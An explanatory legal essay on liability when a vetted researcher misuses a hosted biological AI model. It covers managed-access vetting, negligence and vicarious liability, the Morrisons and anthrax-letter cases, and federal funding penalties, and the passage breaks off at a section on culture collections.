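# Liability of secure enclave operators when vetted researchers misuse biological models

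## Hosted biological models and the claims a victim could bring

A biological AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures. It predicts how a molecule or organism will behave, or proposes a design for a new one. Researchers use these models to look for drug targets, plan experiments and develop vaccines. Some of the same abilities would help someone who wanted to do harm, so some developers keep their most capable models on controlled computers and admit only researchers who have passed a check of identity, employer and purpose.

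If a vetted researcher with valid access uses the model to hurt people, the victims could plausibly sue four parties for compensation. The first is the researcher, or *vetted user*. The second is the *home institution*, the university, company or laboratory that employs or sponsors the researcher. The third is the *operator*, which runs the system, admits users and can see what they do. The fourth is the *developer*, which trained the model and is sometimes the same company as the operator.

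### Why developers host some models instead of releasing them

A developer who releases a model in full publishes its code, its training data and its weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Anyone with the skill and the computers can then train the model further, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never recall it, as Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

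A hosted model stays on the operator's machines, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which takes requests and returns answers without exposing the model itself. The operator can count queries, screen requests, keep a log and close an account. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that even simple monitoring of the number or pattern of queries could flag unusual use, though Carter and Butchello concede that many of the more ambitious methods are underdeveloped.

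Developers can also make a model safer by leaving the worrying data out of its training. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on such data. Leaving it out does seem to matter. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that two well-known biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left out data on viruses. But this also makes a model less useful to honest virologists, whereas hosting can keep the ability and restrict who gets it.

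A *secure enclave* is a stricter form of hosting in which approved users run a model or analyse data in a controlled computing environment but cannot take the model or the raw data away. Health researchers already use such enclaves, which they call trusted research environments. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, researchers bring their code to the data, the code runs on isolated machines, and only results that pass a risk check can leave. The operator approves researchers and their institutions through an *access agreement*, a contract that limits them to public-interest projects and forbids malicious aims. Bloomfield and colleagues want the same arrangement for the most sensitive pathogen data, with an extra check of outgoing results for dangerous biological content. The existing enclaves they cite, such as OpenSAFELY in England, come from health research, and they acknowledge that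 none involves large AI training runs.

A court will mainly be interested in how much the operator of a hosted model knows about its users. The operator has each user's name, employer and stated purpose, and probably a log of their activity, whereas a developer who put a model on the open internet doesn't know who is using it.

### The NTI framework: four risk levels and who gets in

*Managed access* means giving a tool only to users who have passed such checks, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews, a workshop and written comments from more than 30 experts to work out what managed access should involve. They sort biological AI tools into four levels by how readily each tool's abilities could be misused. A tool moves up if its developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across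 a wide range of organisms. They acknowledge that there is no established method for assigning the levels.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
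| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one virus common in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes, with new experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

The checks behind these phrases build on one another. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. A user who must also have a reason for access faces a phone or video call or a look at a government identity document, and then a check for some link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project the operator looks at grant papers or the institution's oversight of the work, and contacts a second person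 there who knows the plans. (Other proposals would have the institution itself vouch for its users.)

At every level above the first, the framework requires one step less vetting if the tool is hosted. An operator that hosts a level 4 tool can therefore comply without reviewing a project plan or calling anyone at the university. That is reasonable only if the operator monitors what its users are doing. Companies that make DNA to order already go further for their riskiest orders. Carter and Butchello note that they often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

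Carter and Butchello make the operator responsible for governing access, but they take no position on who should pay damages when a user who passed vetting misuses a model. Liability comes up only as a concern among the people they interviewed. A small foundation that shares biological datasets listed it among its difficulties, along with hosting fees and paperwork, and an international funder of vaccine research was aware that legal liabilities might arise. There is also no standard licence agreement for these tools that might settle the question by contract.

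### A working example: GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI both develops and operates GPT-Rosalind, a family of language models for life sciences research. The models have extra training in biology and are broader than most of the tools in the NTI table, because they can read the literature, analyse data and help plan experiments.

OpenAI launched the first version of GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a preview for qualified business customers in the United States. The model left preview on 11 September 2026 and became available worldwide to eligible organisations, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In October, OpenAI added sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, which it describes in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

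Under OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, only organisations can apply for access, not individuals. The applicant must have authority to represent an organisation with a business agreement, or must lead a laboratory at a US university. A university email address is not enough, because approval of one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the campus. Of the two access tiers, Discovery is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring, while Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review. Approved organisations may use the models only for internal work and may not share their access with outsiders.

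OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview period, requires an institution to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The institution must have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named individual accountable for safety. It must limit access to people with a defined and approved need, and withdraw that access promptly. Whoever submits the form certifies that the answers are accurate and goes through a government identity check.

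OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), a safety document, describes trusted access, which depends on this vetting, as the "primary safeguard". The company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also chose not to give this version the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its mainstream models. Instead, it looks for misuse with automated classifiers, account signals and, in some cases, specialist review, and it can narrow or revoke access.

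The NTI checks are mostly on the individual, while OpenAI's are mostly on the institution, which then has to decide which of its own people have a legitimate need. If one of those people misuses the model, a victim's lawyer can challenge judgements made by at least two organisations.

### An invented case

No court appears to have ruled yet on a vetted user's misuse of a hosted biological model, which is unsurprising given that GPT-Rosalind dates only from April 2026. A victim's lawyers would have to argue from general rules and from older cases about other dangerous things. The following example, in which every figure is invented, helps show how the rules fit together.

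A company develops a biological model, and a separate non-profit hosts it in a secure enclave. A university researcher passes the non-profit's checks, receives valid access and then deliberately misuses the model, causing $2 billion of harm. The non-profit has $50 million in assets and $20 million of insurance, so it could pay at most $70 million, or 3.5% of the harm, and paying that would force it to close.

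### Crime, tort and contract

The researcher would probably face prosecution. In a criminal case, the state brings the charge, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. A court may also order a convicted person to compensate victims, but they can collect no more than that person owns.

*Tort* is the branch of law that lets someone who has suffered a wrong sue for money. The victim brings the claim and usually has to show only that it is probably true. A tort case and a criminal case can come out differently, so one jury could convict the researcher of a crime and another could find that the university did nothing wrong.

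Under contract law, a stranger who fell ill generally cannot sue on the access agreement, because it might bind the operator, the university and the researcher but the stranger never signed it. There are narrow exceptions for people the parties meant to benefit. Contracts matter more when the defendants dispute who should bear the loss. They often contain an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's losses from outside claims. OpenAI's *Service terms*, for example, include one for certain intellectual-property claims against API customers.

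### Negligence

Against the university, the operator and the developer, the natural claim is negligence, which is roughly carelessness that causes harm. Lawyers usually break it into four elements, and the victim has to prove all of them:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the victim a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the victim's position. This is awkward here, because courts in the United States and England do not generally make one party protect strangers from another person's crimes. There are exceptions, and much of a victim's case would turn on them.
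2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable organisation in its place would have taken. Perhaps the operator never checked the researcher's identity, or ignored its own alerts for a month.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A deliberate crime by somebody else can count as a *superseding cause*, a later event that ends the responsibility of those who acted earlier.
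4. **Damage.** The victim suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Injury, death and damage to property qualify. Courts are much more reluctant about purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost trade during an outbreak, and those could make up a large part of a $2 billion total.

An operator can breach its duty and still win the case. Suppose the non-profit ignored every alarm, but the researcher got only information from the model that was already in a library. The victim could prove breach but would lose on causation.

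### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under *strict liability*, the victim does not have to show the defendant was careless. Courts have traditionally applied it to a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, and modern law applies a version of it to defective products. The victim still has to prove that the activity or product caused the harm. Whether running a biological model belongs on that list is an open question.

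*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. A victim might therefore have two separate claims against the university. One is negligence, if the university supervised the researcher badly. The other is vicarious liability, if the researcher was doing the university's work at the time, and for that claim the quality of the supervision would not matter.

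In the invented case, the victims prove negligence against all three organisations and the court divides the fault like this:

| Party | Share of fault | Same share of the $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 60% | $1.2 billion |
| Operator (the non-profit) | 25% | $500 million |
| University | 10% | $200 million |
| Developer (the company) | 5% | $100 million |

The operator's share is about seven times its combined assets and insurance. The researcher's share is far more than any academic could pay, so the victims have a strong reason to seek that money from someone else. The university is an obvious target. Its 10% share reflects only its own carelessness, and if the court also held it vicariously liable for the researcher, it would owe $1.4 billion instead of $200 million.

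## The researcher and the home institution

### Prosecuting and suing the researcher

The researcher is the easiest defendant to win a case against, but the least able to pay damages. In the United States, prosecutors would probably bring charges under section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison, including for attempts, threats and conspiracies. US courts can also hear cases about conduct abroad if the offender or the victim is a US national.

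The US Code makes it a lesser offence to knowingly possess an agent of a type or quantity that research or another peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. To convict someone of this offence, prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned to use the agent as a weapon.

Both offences concern physical things, and a design on a screen is not a biological agent. If the police arrested the researcher before anyone had made anything, the likely charge would be attempt or conspiracy, with the operator's logs as evidence.

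The British counterpart is the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*. Section 1 makes it an offence to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The maximum sentence is again life. The Act also covers some conduct abroad and offences by corporate bodies, although it would be hard to convict a university whose managers knew nothing about the crime.

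In a civil case, the victims would sue the researcher for an intentional wrong. For physical injury that is usually battery, which means deliberately causing harmful contact with another person's body. This avoids many of the difficulties of a negligence claim. The victims would not have to show that the researcher owed strangers a duty of care, because everyone has a duty not to injure people on purpose. An American jury could add punitive damages, and the researcher would still owe the debt after bankruptcy, because US law does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury.

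Collecting the money is another matter. Personal liability insurance normally excludes harm that the policyholder intended. Suppose the $2 billion of harm in the invented case falls on 5,000 people, an average of $400,000 each, and the researcher has a house and savings worth $1 million. If the victims take all of it, they get $200 each. The researcher will then be in prison and earning almost nothing. (Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*.)

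### Vicarious liability and deliberate crime

The university has far more money, but to hold it vicariously liable, the victims have to show that the researcher was an employee, or close enough to one, and was acting within the *scope of employment*. It is not obvious that a doctoral student on a stipend or a visiting scholar meets the first condition.

The usual American test appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that judges often follow. An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control, but not when pursuing an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. So a nightclub is probably liable if its bouncer injures a customer while throwing him out, but it isn't liable if the bouncer drives across town after work and attacks an old rival.

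Some American courts are more generous to victims. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some valves on the dry dock holding it, and the dock partly sank. A federal appeals court held the government liable, even though the sailor was not trying to help the Coast Guard, because it was foreseeable that sailors coming and going would do some damage to the dock. A victim's lawyer would certainly cite the case, but a biological attack on strangers is very different from the ordinary risks of running a university.

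The closest English case is about payroll data. The UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020), describes a leak by Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons who had a grudge against the company. In November 2013, Skelton copied payroll data that he handled for work onto a personal USB stick and took it home. He put the data on a file-sharing website in January 2014 and later sent it to newspapers. He was sentenced to eight years in prison. According to CPB Law's *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020), the data covered about 100,000 employees, over 9,000 of whom claimed compensation from Morrisons.

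*The vicarious liability of employers for employees* recounts that the High Court found Morrisons vicariously liable for Skelton's leak, though not itself to blame, and that the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal in October 2018. The High Court judge had relied on *Mohamud*, a 2016 decision in which the Supreme Court held the same company liable for a petrol station attendant's assault on a customer.

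On 1 April 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the result. According to the UKSC Blog's *New judgment WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, the lower courts had misunderstood the principles, and publishing the data was not part of Skelton's "field of activities" because he had no authority to do it. The opportunity his job gave him was not enough to make Morrisons liable. His motive also mattered, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against Morrisons rather than doing its business, even badly. 7BR's *WM Morrisons Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) suggests that the decision might narrow the law and that it is hard at first glance to reconcile with *Mohamud*.

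A vetted researcher who misuses a model looks a lot like Skelton. In both cases, the employer arranged the access and the employee used it for a private purpose that would have horrified the employer. If anything, the university is in a better position than Skelton's employer, because Skelton's victims were his employer's own staff, while the researcher's victims may have no connection to the university.

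The victims can reply that a researcher's job is much more open-ended than sending payroll files to an auditor, so many of the early steps (running the model, comparing designs, ordering materials) might be ordinary work. But Skelton was doing ordinary work when he received the data, and that didn't help the claimants. The victims can also argue that English courts sometimes make employers pay for deliberate crimes. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), which Lord Reed discussed in his judgment (Nicholls, 2020, *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'*), a school's owners were liable for a warden who sexually abused boys in its boarding house. But the owners had put the warden in charge of those boys, whereas a university doesn't put members of the public in its researchers' care.

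The claim is much stronger if the researcher was trying to do the job. Suppose the researcher ignored the model's terms of use and the university's safety rules to finish a funded project, and something escaped. The researcher was careless or even reckless, but was still working for the university. In the invented case, the difference between these two motives could be worth $1.2 billion to the victims, which is the researcher's whole share.

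### Negligent hiring, supervision and retention

If vicarious liability fails, the victims can argue that the university itself was careless about its employee. In American law, an employer's duty to take care over its employees can extend to things they do outside the scope of employment, so this claim is more promising than vicarious liability after a deliberate crime. The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* limits the duty mostly to employees who are on the employer's premises or using its property, and a researcher who logs in from home might fall outside that rule. Under the newer *Restatement (Third)*, the test is more broadly whether the job made it easier for the employee to cause the harm, and access that depends on the employer's approval would seem to qualify.

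The main dispute would be over what the university knew, or should have known, and when. To prove negligent hiring, the victims must show that a reasonable check before the appointment would have found a warning sign. For negligent supervision or retention, the sign can come later, but the university must have had time to act on it. In either case, the sign has to point to roughly the kind of danger that came about. A record of late grant reports and rude emails would not be enough, but threats against the public would be, and a discovery that the researcher had lied about an experiment's purpose probably would be too.

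Morrisons won on this point even in the High Court. The company had disciplined Skelton a few months before he took the data, but the judge did not think it should have realised that he was a threat to the payroll database. Very few employees who resent a warning commit a serious crime over it.

The outcome was different in *Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004), where a police officer left his post, took the station's revolver to a bar and fired at people there out of jealousy, wounding a tourist. The Privy Council, the territory's final court of appeal, held that the government was not vicariously liable, because the officer had abandoned his duties. But the government was liable for its own negligence, because the police had given him access to a gun when they should have known he was unsuitable.

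*Hartwell* is probably the best English-law precedent for victims of a vetted researcher. They would argue that the university gave an unsuitable person access to something dangerous. The university would reply that the revolver in *Hartwell* was dangerous in anyone's hands, whereas a biological model can't injure anyone without a good deal of laboratory work. That reply seems weaker for a model that the operator restricted because of what it could help someone make.

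The conditions of access could also affect what a court expects a university to know. If a university certified on OpenAI's application form that it had a process for reporting misconduct but had none, the victims would have a written admission that it should have had one. If it did have a process and a colleague reported the researcher, the university would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. A state university might be immune from these claims.

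### Vouching for researchers: the "Know Your Scientist" proposal

Some proposals would give the home institution a more formal part in vetting. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, borrow from the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. They argue that software can't yet reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so it makes more sense to check the person asking for it. Their proposal has three tiers:

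1. **Institutional gatekeeping.** Researchers apply through their home institution and not directly to the host (the operator, in the terms used here). The institution confirms the researcher's identity, role and purpose, and checks government exclusion lists. The host decides which institutions it trusts, and is stricter for riskier models.
2. **Output screening.** The host compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. It can freeze a suspicious result until a person has reviewed it. A virus-like sequence would be unsurprising from someone developing an influenza vaccine, but not from someone who had said they were studying mitochondrial genomes.
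3. **Behavioural monitoring.** The host looks for patterns over time that don't fit the researcher's stated purpose. A person, not a program, decides whether to suspend access.

An institution could also sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher, and would then take responsibility for overseeing that person.

Feldman and colleagues claim that hosts would benefit from leaving vetting to institutions because this reduces the hosts' "risk exposure". This is only partly convincing as a claim about liability, because they don't say how much of that exposure is legal, and the penalties they describe for a careless institution are damage to its reputation and loss of access.

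Vouching for a researcher would increase the institution's exposure to liability. Under a rule that many American courts accept, someone who takes on a task for another party, and should realise that it protects outsiders, can owe those outsiders reasonable care in doing it. The rule applies, for instance, where the other party relied on the task being done. It seems to cover a university that tells a host "we have checked this person".

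In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts had written glowing letters of recommendation for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another district hired him, and a student there alleged that he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the districts that wrote the letters, even though they had no connection to her. The decision depended on the letters being misleading, and the court did not require former employers to volunteer everything they knew. A university would therefore risk liability if it vouched for a researcher while hiding a serious complaint, but probably not if it took care and made an honest mistake.

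The host still has its own duties. Feldman and colleagues themselves say that hosts have an "independent and complementary responsibility", because only the host can see how people use the model. A host that adopted all three tiers would screen outputs and track behaviour, so it might learn of a problem before the university did. It would be odd to let the host then blame the university for missing that problem.

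Suppose the university in the invented case had vouched for the researcher, and the court therefore moved ten percentage points of fault from the operator to the university. The operator's share would fall from $500 million to $300 million, still more than four times the $70 million it can pay, so it would become insolvent either way. The change matters more to the university, whose share would double to $400 million. A well-advised university might refuse to vouch for anyone, or might ask the host for an indemnity first.

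The proposal also offers less protection against the researcher in the invented case than against an impostor. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a genuine affiliation could do legitimate work while slowly testing the system's limits, and that no access control fully solves this. Courts would also have little established practice to compare a university's conduct with. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends that verified scientists under institutional oversight get some of the restricted material. But it also notes that nobody has systematically deployed institution-based verification for AI biosecurity. OpenAI's vetting for GPT-Rosalind is a start, though it covers only one company's models.

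### Fines, lost funding and lost access

A university can face severe penalties even if it pays the victims nothing. One source is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register and control access, and the federal government runs a security check on each person with access. Congress set the maximum civil fine for a violation at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustments for inflation. In 2008, Texas A&M University paid $1 million after failing to report infections and exposures among laboratory staff. The programme covers physical materials, so misuse of a model would not break its rules until somebody held a listed agent.

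Losing federal research money would hurt the institution much more. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a pathogen more harmful in ways that could seriously affect society. The order requires agencies to write enforcement terms into every life-sciences grant and contract. Under these terms, the government may treat a grant recipient's violation as the employer's own. It can cut off current funding immediately and bar the institution from federal life-sciences grants for up to five years.

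An American funding agency may attribute a researcher's violation to the university, whatever the researcher's motive. This is close to the opposite of *Morrisons*, where an English court would not attribute Skelton's private crime to his employer.

Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money with a false claim. A university that falsely certified its compliance could face a lawsuit on top of the lost grants. Whistleblowers can bring these suits and keep part of the proceeds. People who caught the disease can't sue under the order, because it includes a clause saying that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

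The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, now implements the order. It repeats the penalties and adds duties for institutions. Lead researchers must state in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous gain-of-function research, and a designated official at the institution must certify the application. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up a review body of at least five experts. A researcher whose reviewed project may have become dangerous gain-of-function work must stop and report it within 24 hours.

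Purely computational work is mostly outside the ban, even if it involves designing new forms of biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" (a listed foreign country, institution or person) takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to use computational work to create or modify a dangerous agent. So a researcher who only queried a hosted model would probably not put the university's grants at risk under this policy, but one who used the results in a laboratory could.

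The policy is not yet fully in force. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance and keeps flagged projects paused in the meantime. That period ended on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed NIH's guidance as pending. The funding ban does not currently cover privately funded research, but a government working group will consider extending controls to it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

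For a large university, these sums could be about as large as a damages award. A university that received $400 million a year in federal life-sciences funding (another invented figure) would lose $2 billion over a five-year ban, as much as all the harm in the invented case. The victims would get none of that money, and the university would have less left to pay them.

A quicker penalty is to cut off access to the model, which the operator can do without a court or federal agency if the access agreement allows it. Feldman and colleagues would let hosts ban an institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users or ignored misconduct. They would also let hosts share lists of banned people and institutions to keep them from moving to another host. Banning a whole institution could punish hundreds of honest researchers for one colleague's crime. Each host would handle its own appeals, so a university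 on a shared list might have to argue its case separately with every company that used the list.

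## Lawsuits over pathogens taken from laboratories and culture collections

The closest precedent for liability when a vetted researcher misuses a biological model is a lawsuit over the anthrax letters of 2001. A victim's widow sued the US government and a research contractor, claiming that poor laboratory security had let the attacker obtain the bacteria. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory working with such material owes the general public a duty of care, but the case settled before she had to prove the rest of her claim.

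### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to media companies in Florida and New York and to two US senators. Robert Stevens, a photo editor for a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, inhaled some and died on 5 October. Four other people died and 17 fell ill, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. to Pay $2.5M in Florida Man’s Anthrax Death* (2011).

Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist who had studied anthrax for more than 25 years, controlled the flask. ABA Journal's *US Settles Suit with Anthrax Victim's Family for $2.5 Million* reports that Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to indict him. The FBI concluded that he had sent the letters.

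That conclusion was never tested at trial. ProPublica describes the evidence against Ivins as circumstantial and reports that as many as 219 people had access to spores from his flask. A National Academy of Sciences committee said in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from.

If the FBI was right, Ivins was much like the researcher in the hypothetical case. He had his employer's approval, valid access and a legitimate project. An expert panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later found that his medical records contained enough to disqualify him from a security clearance, but nobody had followed up on that information.

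### The claims against the government and Battelle

Maureen Stevens, the widow, sued the United States in federal court under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for a government employee's negligence where a private person would be liable. She sued the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation that also worked with anthrax, in state court, and Battelle moved that case to federal court.

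She alleged in her claim against the government that samples had been missing from USAMRIID since 1992, and that managers knew this but still failed to secure the anthrax. Her claim against Battelle was more about vetting. She accused Battelle of hiring people without background checks, supervising them badly and failing to monitor those who had access.

She originally claimed strict liability against the government too. The government replied that the Act doesn't allow such claims, and she conceded the point, so the case went ahead on negligence alone.

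The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they owed Robert Stevens no duty of care. They relied on section 315 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which no one has a duty to control a third person's conduct without a special relationship to that person or the victim. Stevens was a stranger to them, and the attacker had not yet been identified.

In 2005, Judge Daniel Hurley refused to dismiss the claims, though he acknowledged that the theory he was accepting had "no precedent in American jurisprudence" in a bioterrorism case. The defendants appealed. In *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2007), Judge Kravitch asked whether a gun shop that kept leaving its door unlocked after thefts would escape liability if a thief shot a stranger. Florida law did not clearly settle whether the defendants owed a duty, so the federal appeals court referred that question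 to the Florida Supreme Court.

Florida law governed the question of duty only because Stevens died in Florida. The alleged carelessness occurred in Maryland, but Maryland's choice-of-law rules apply the law of the place of injury. If an outbreak crossed state lines, one laboratory or operator could therefore face different rules on duty for different victims.

### The Florida Supreme Court's reasoning

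Justice Anstead (2008), in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc*, wrote for a majority of four, with one justice dissenting and two taking no part. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A duty can come from a statute, from a court's reading of a statute, from earlier cases or from the general facts of the dispute. Stevens's widow relied on the facts.
2. Florida's test for the last of these is whether the defendant's conduct created a *foreseeable zone of risk*, meaning a general threat of harm to others that the defendant could have anticipated. It comes from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about an underground electricity cable. The greater the risk, the more care the defendant must take.
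3. Another person's crime doesn't necessarily take the harm outside that zone. Under section 302B of the *Restatement*, an act can be negligent if the actor should realise that it creates an unreasonable risk of harm through someone else's conduct, even criminal conduct. The official comments limit this mainly to two situations. Either the actor's own positive act has exposed the victim to a high risk of such a crime, or the actor has a special responsibility to the victim.
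4. Growing, testing and handling anthrax are positive acts. Doing them without proper security is a careless way of acting, and so section 302B applies without any special relationship.
5. Anthrax poses an exceptional risk, and members of the public can do almost nothing to protect themselves once it is loose. The laboratory's duty is correspondingly heavy.

The court therefore held that a laboratory that makes, grows, tests or handles "ultrahazardous materials" owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to prevent their unauthorised interception and release.

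The defendants fought the fourth step hardest. They argued that the widow was really complaining about an omission, the failure to stop a thief, and that any claimant could turn an omission into an act by describing it differently. The majority answered with a textbook example of a train driver who fails to blow the whistle. In a sense the driver has done nothing, but we call this driving the train badly. The test is whether the defendant made the victim's position worse or merely failed to improve it.

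That answer is persuasive for a laboratory, because without its anthrax there would have been nothing to steal, but it doesn't fully meet the government's objection. Almost any organisation takes some action before it fails to prevent a crime, so a court that didn't want to impose a duty could probably describe the same facts as an omission. In *Grunow v. Valor Corp.* (2005), an earlier Florida case that the defendants cited, an appeals court refused to hold a handgun distributor liable to the widow of a teacher whom a student had shot. She had argued that the distributor should have sold the gun with safety mechanisms to prevent unauthorised use.

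Judge Hurley had cited in support *Shurben v. Dollar Rent-A-Car* (1996), in which criminals in Miami attacked a British tourist driving a car whose number plate marked it as rented. The tourist could sue because the company should have known that criminals were picking out such cars. But the tourist was the company's customer, whereas Stevens had no dealings with USAMRIID or Battelle.

Justice Wells dissented on two main grounds. He thought the majority had used the wrong branch of law, because Florida already had a rule of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. That rule protects only people whom the defendant should recognise as likely to be harmed. He also read *McCain* more narrowly, as a duty only to people who might foreseeably come into contact with the equipment.

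The majority answered the first point well by saying that the widow had dropped her strict liability claim, and that an organisation doing something very dangerous still has to do it carefully. Wells objected that Florida should not change its law to fit the Federal Tort Claims Act, particularly as the Act did not protect Battelle. This is fair, but his own approach would oddly limit a laboratory's duty to the people nearest to it, when the reason for worrying about a pathogen is that it can reach people much further away.

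### The settlement, and what nobody proved

In March 2009, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit sent *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* back to Judge Hurley. The widow then had to show that the government had been careless and that this had led to her husband's death.

The government attacked both parts. In the U.S. government's *Defendant United States’ Statement of Material Facts Not in Genuine Dispute* (2011), its lawyers argued that the "missing" samples of 1992 had never been a danger to anyone. They were dead specimens prepared for microscopy, stored outside the Army base, and staff had accounted for all of them by January 2002. If that is right, it removes much of the evidence that managers had ignored a history of losses. Judge Hurley had mentioned that history in finding a duty, but at that stage he had to assume that the complaint was true. (The U.S. government's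 *Defendant United States’ Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Subject-Matter Jurisdiction* (2011) raised a separate defence of immunity for assault and battery, which treats an employee's attack differently from a visitor's.)

The widow's lawyers had trouble deciding whether to accept that Ivins was the killer. According to ProPublica, they eventually argued that the Army should have stopped him working with anthrax once it learned that he was receiving mental health treatment. They also argued that security was so poor that somebody could have removed a tiny sample in many ways. Treatment alone would be weak evidence that he was dangerous, because most people who receive it are not. The records that the Saathoff panel described would have been much stronger evidence.

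The Justice Department's civil lawyers told the court that Ivins's containment laboratory lacked the equipment to make the material in the letters, which helped their defence but undermined the FBI's case against him. After the FBI and the department's criminal lawyers complained, the civil lawyers filed ten corrections. PBS's *Judge Allows Feds to Revise Filing in Anthrax Case* reports that they also withdrew statements suggesting that live spores from the flask had gone to more laboratories than the FBI had said.

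An operator could face a similar conflict, because logs that help convict a researcher may also help victims prove that the crime depended on the operator's system.

The government settled in November 2011 for $2.5 million, without admitting fault, and the widow agreed to drop all her other claims over the death. The family had sought $50 million, and legal fees could take up to $625,000 of the settlement. At the time, the judge was about to rule on the government's request to end the case, and The Washington Times (2011) reports that he had set a trial for early 2012. The settlement also required the family's lawyers to return the protected documents, which kept much of the evidence on security from public view.

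The court therefore decided that, under Florida law, a laboratory handling ultrahazardous material can owe a duty of care to a stranger whom a criminal kills with it. It did not decide whether USAMRIID or Battelle was careless, whether better security would have stopped the attack, or which laboratory's anthrax the attacker used. Courts in other states don't have to follow the ruling, and it doesn't seem to have helped many of the other victims. According to FindLaw, judges dismissed other suits over the letters, and in 2004 one ruled that the US Postal Service was immune from a claim by its own workers.

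### Larry Wayne Harris and the sale of plague bacteria

The Stevens case was about an alleged failure to guard a dangerous organism. Culture collections, however, exist to send organisms to other people. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), for example, is a non-profit that stores microbes and cell lines and sells samples to laboratories.

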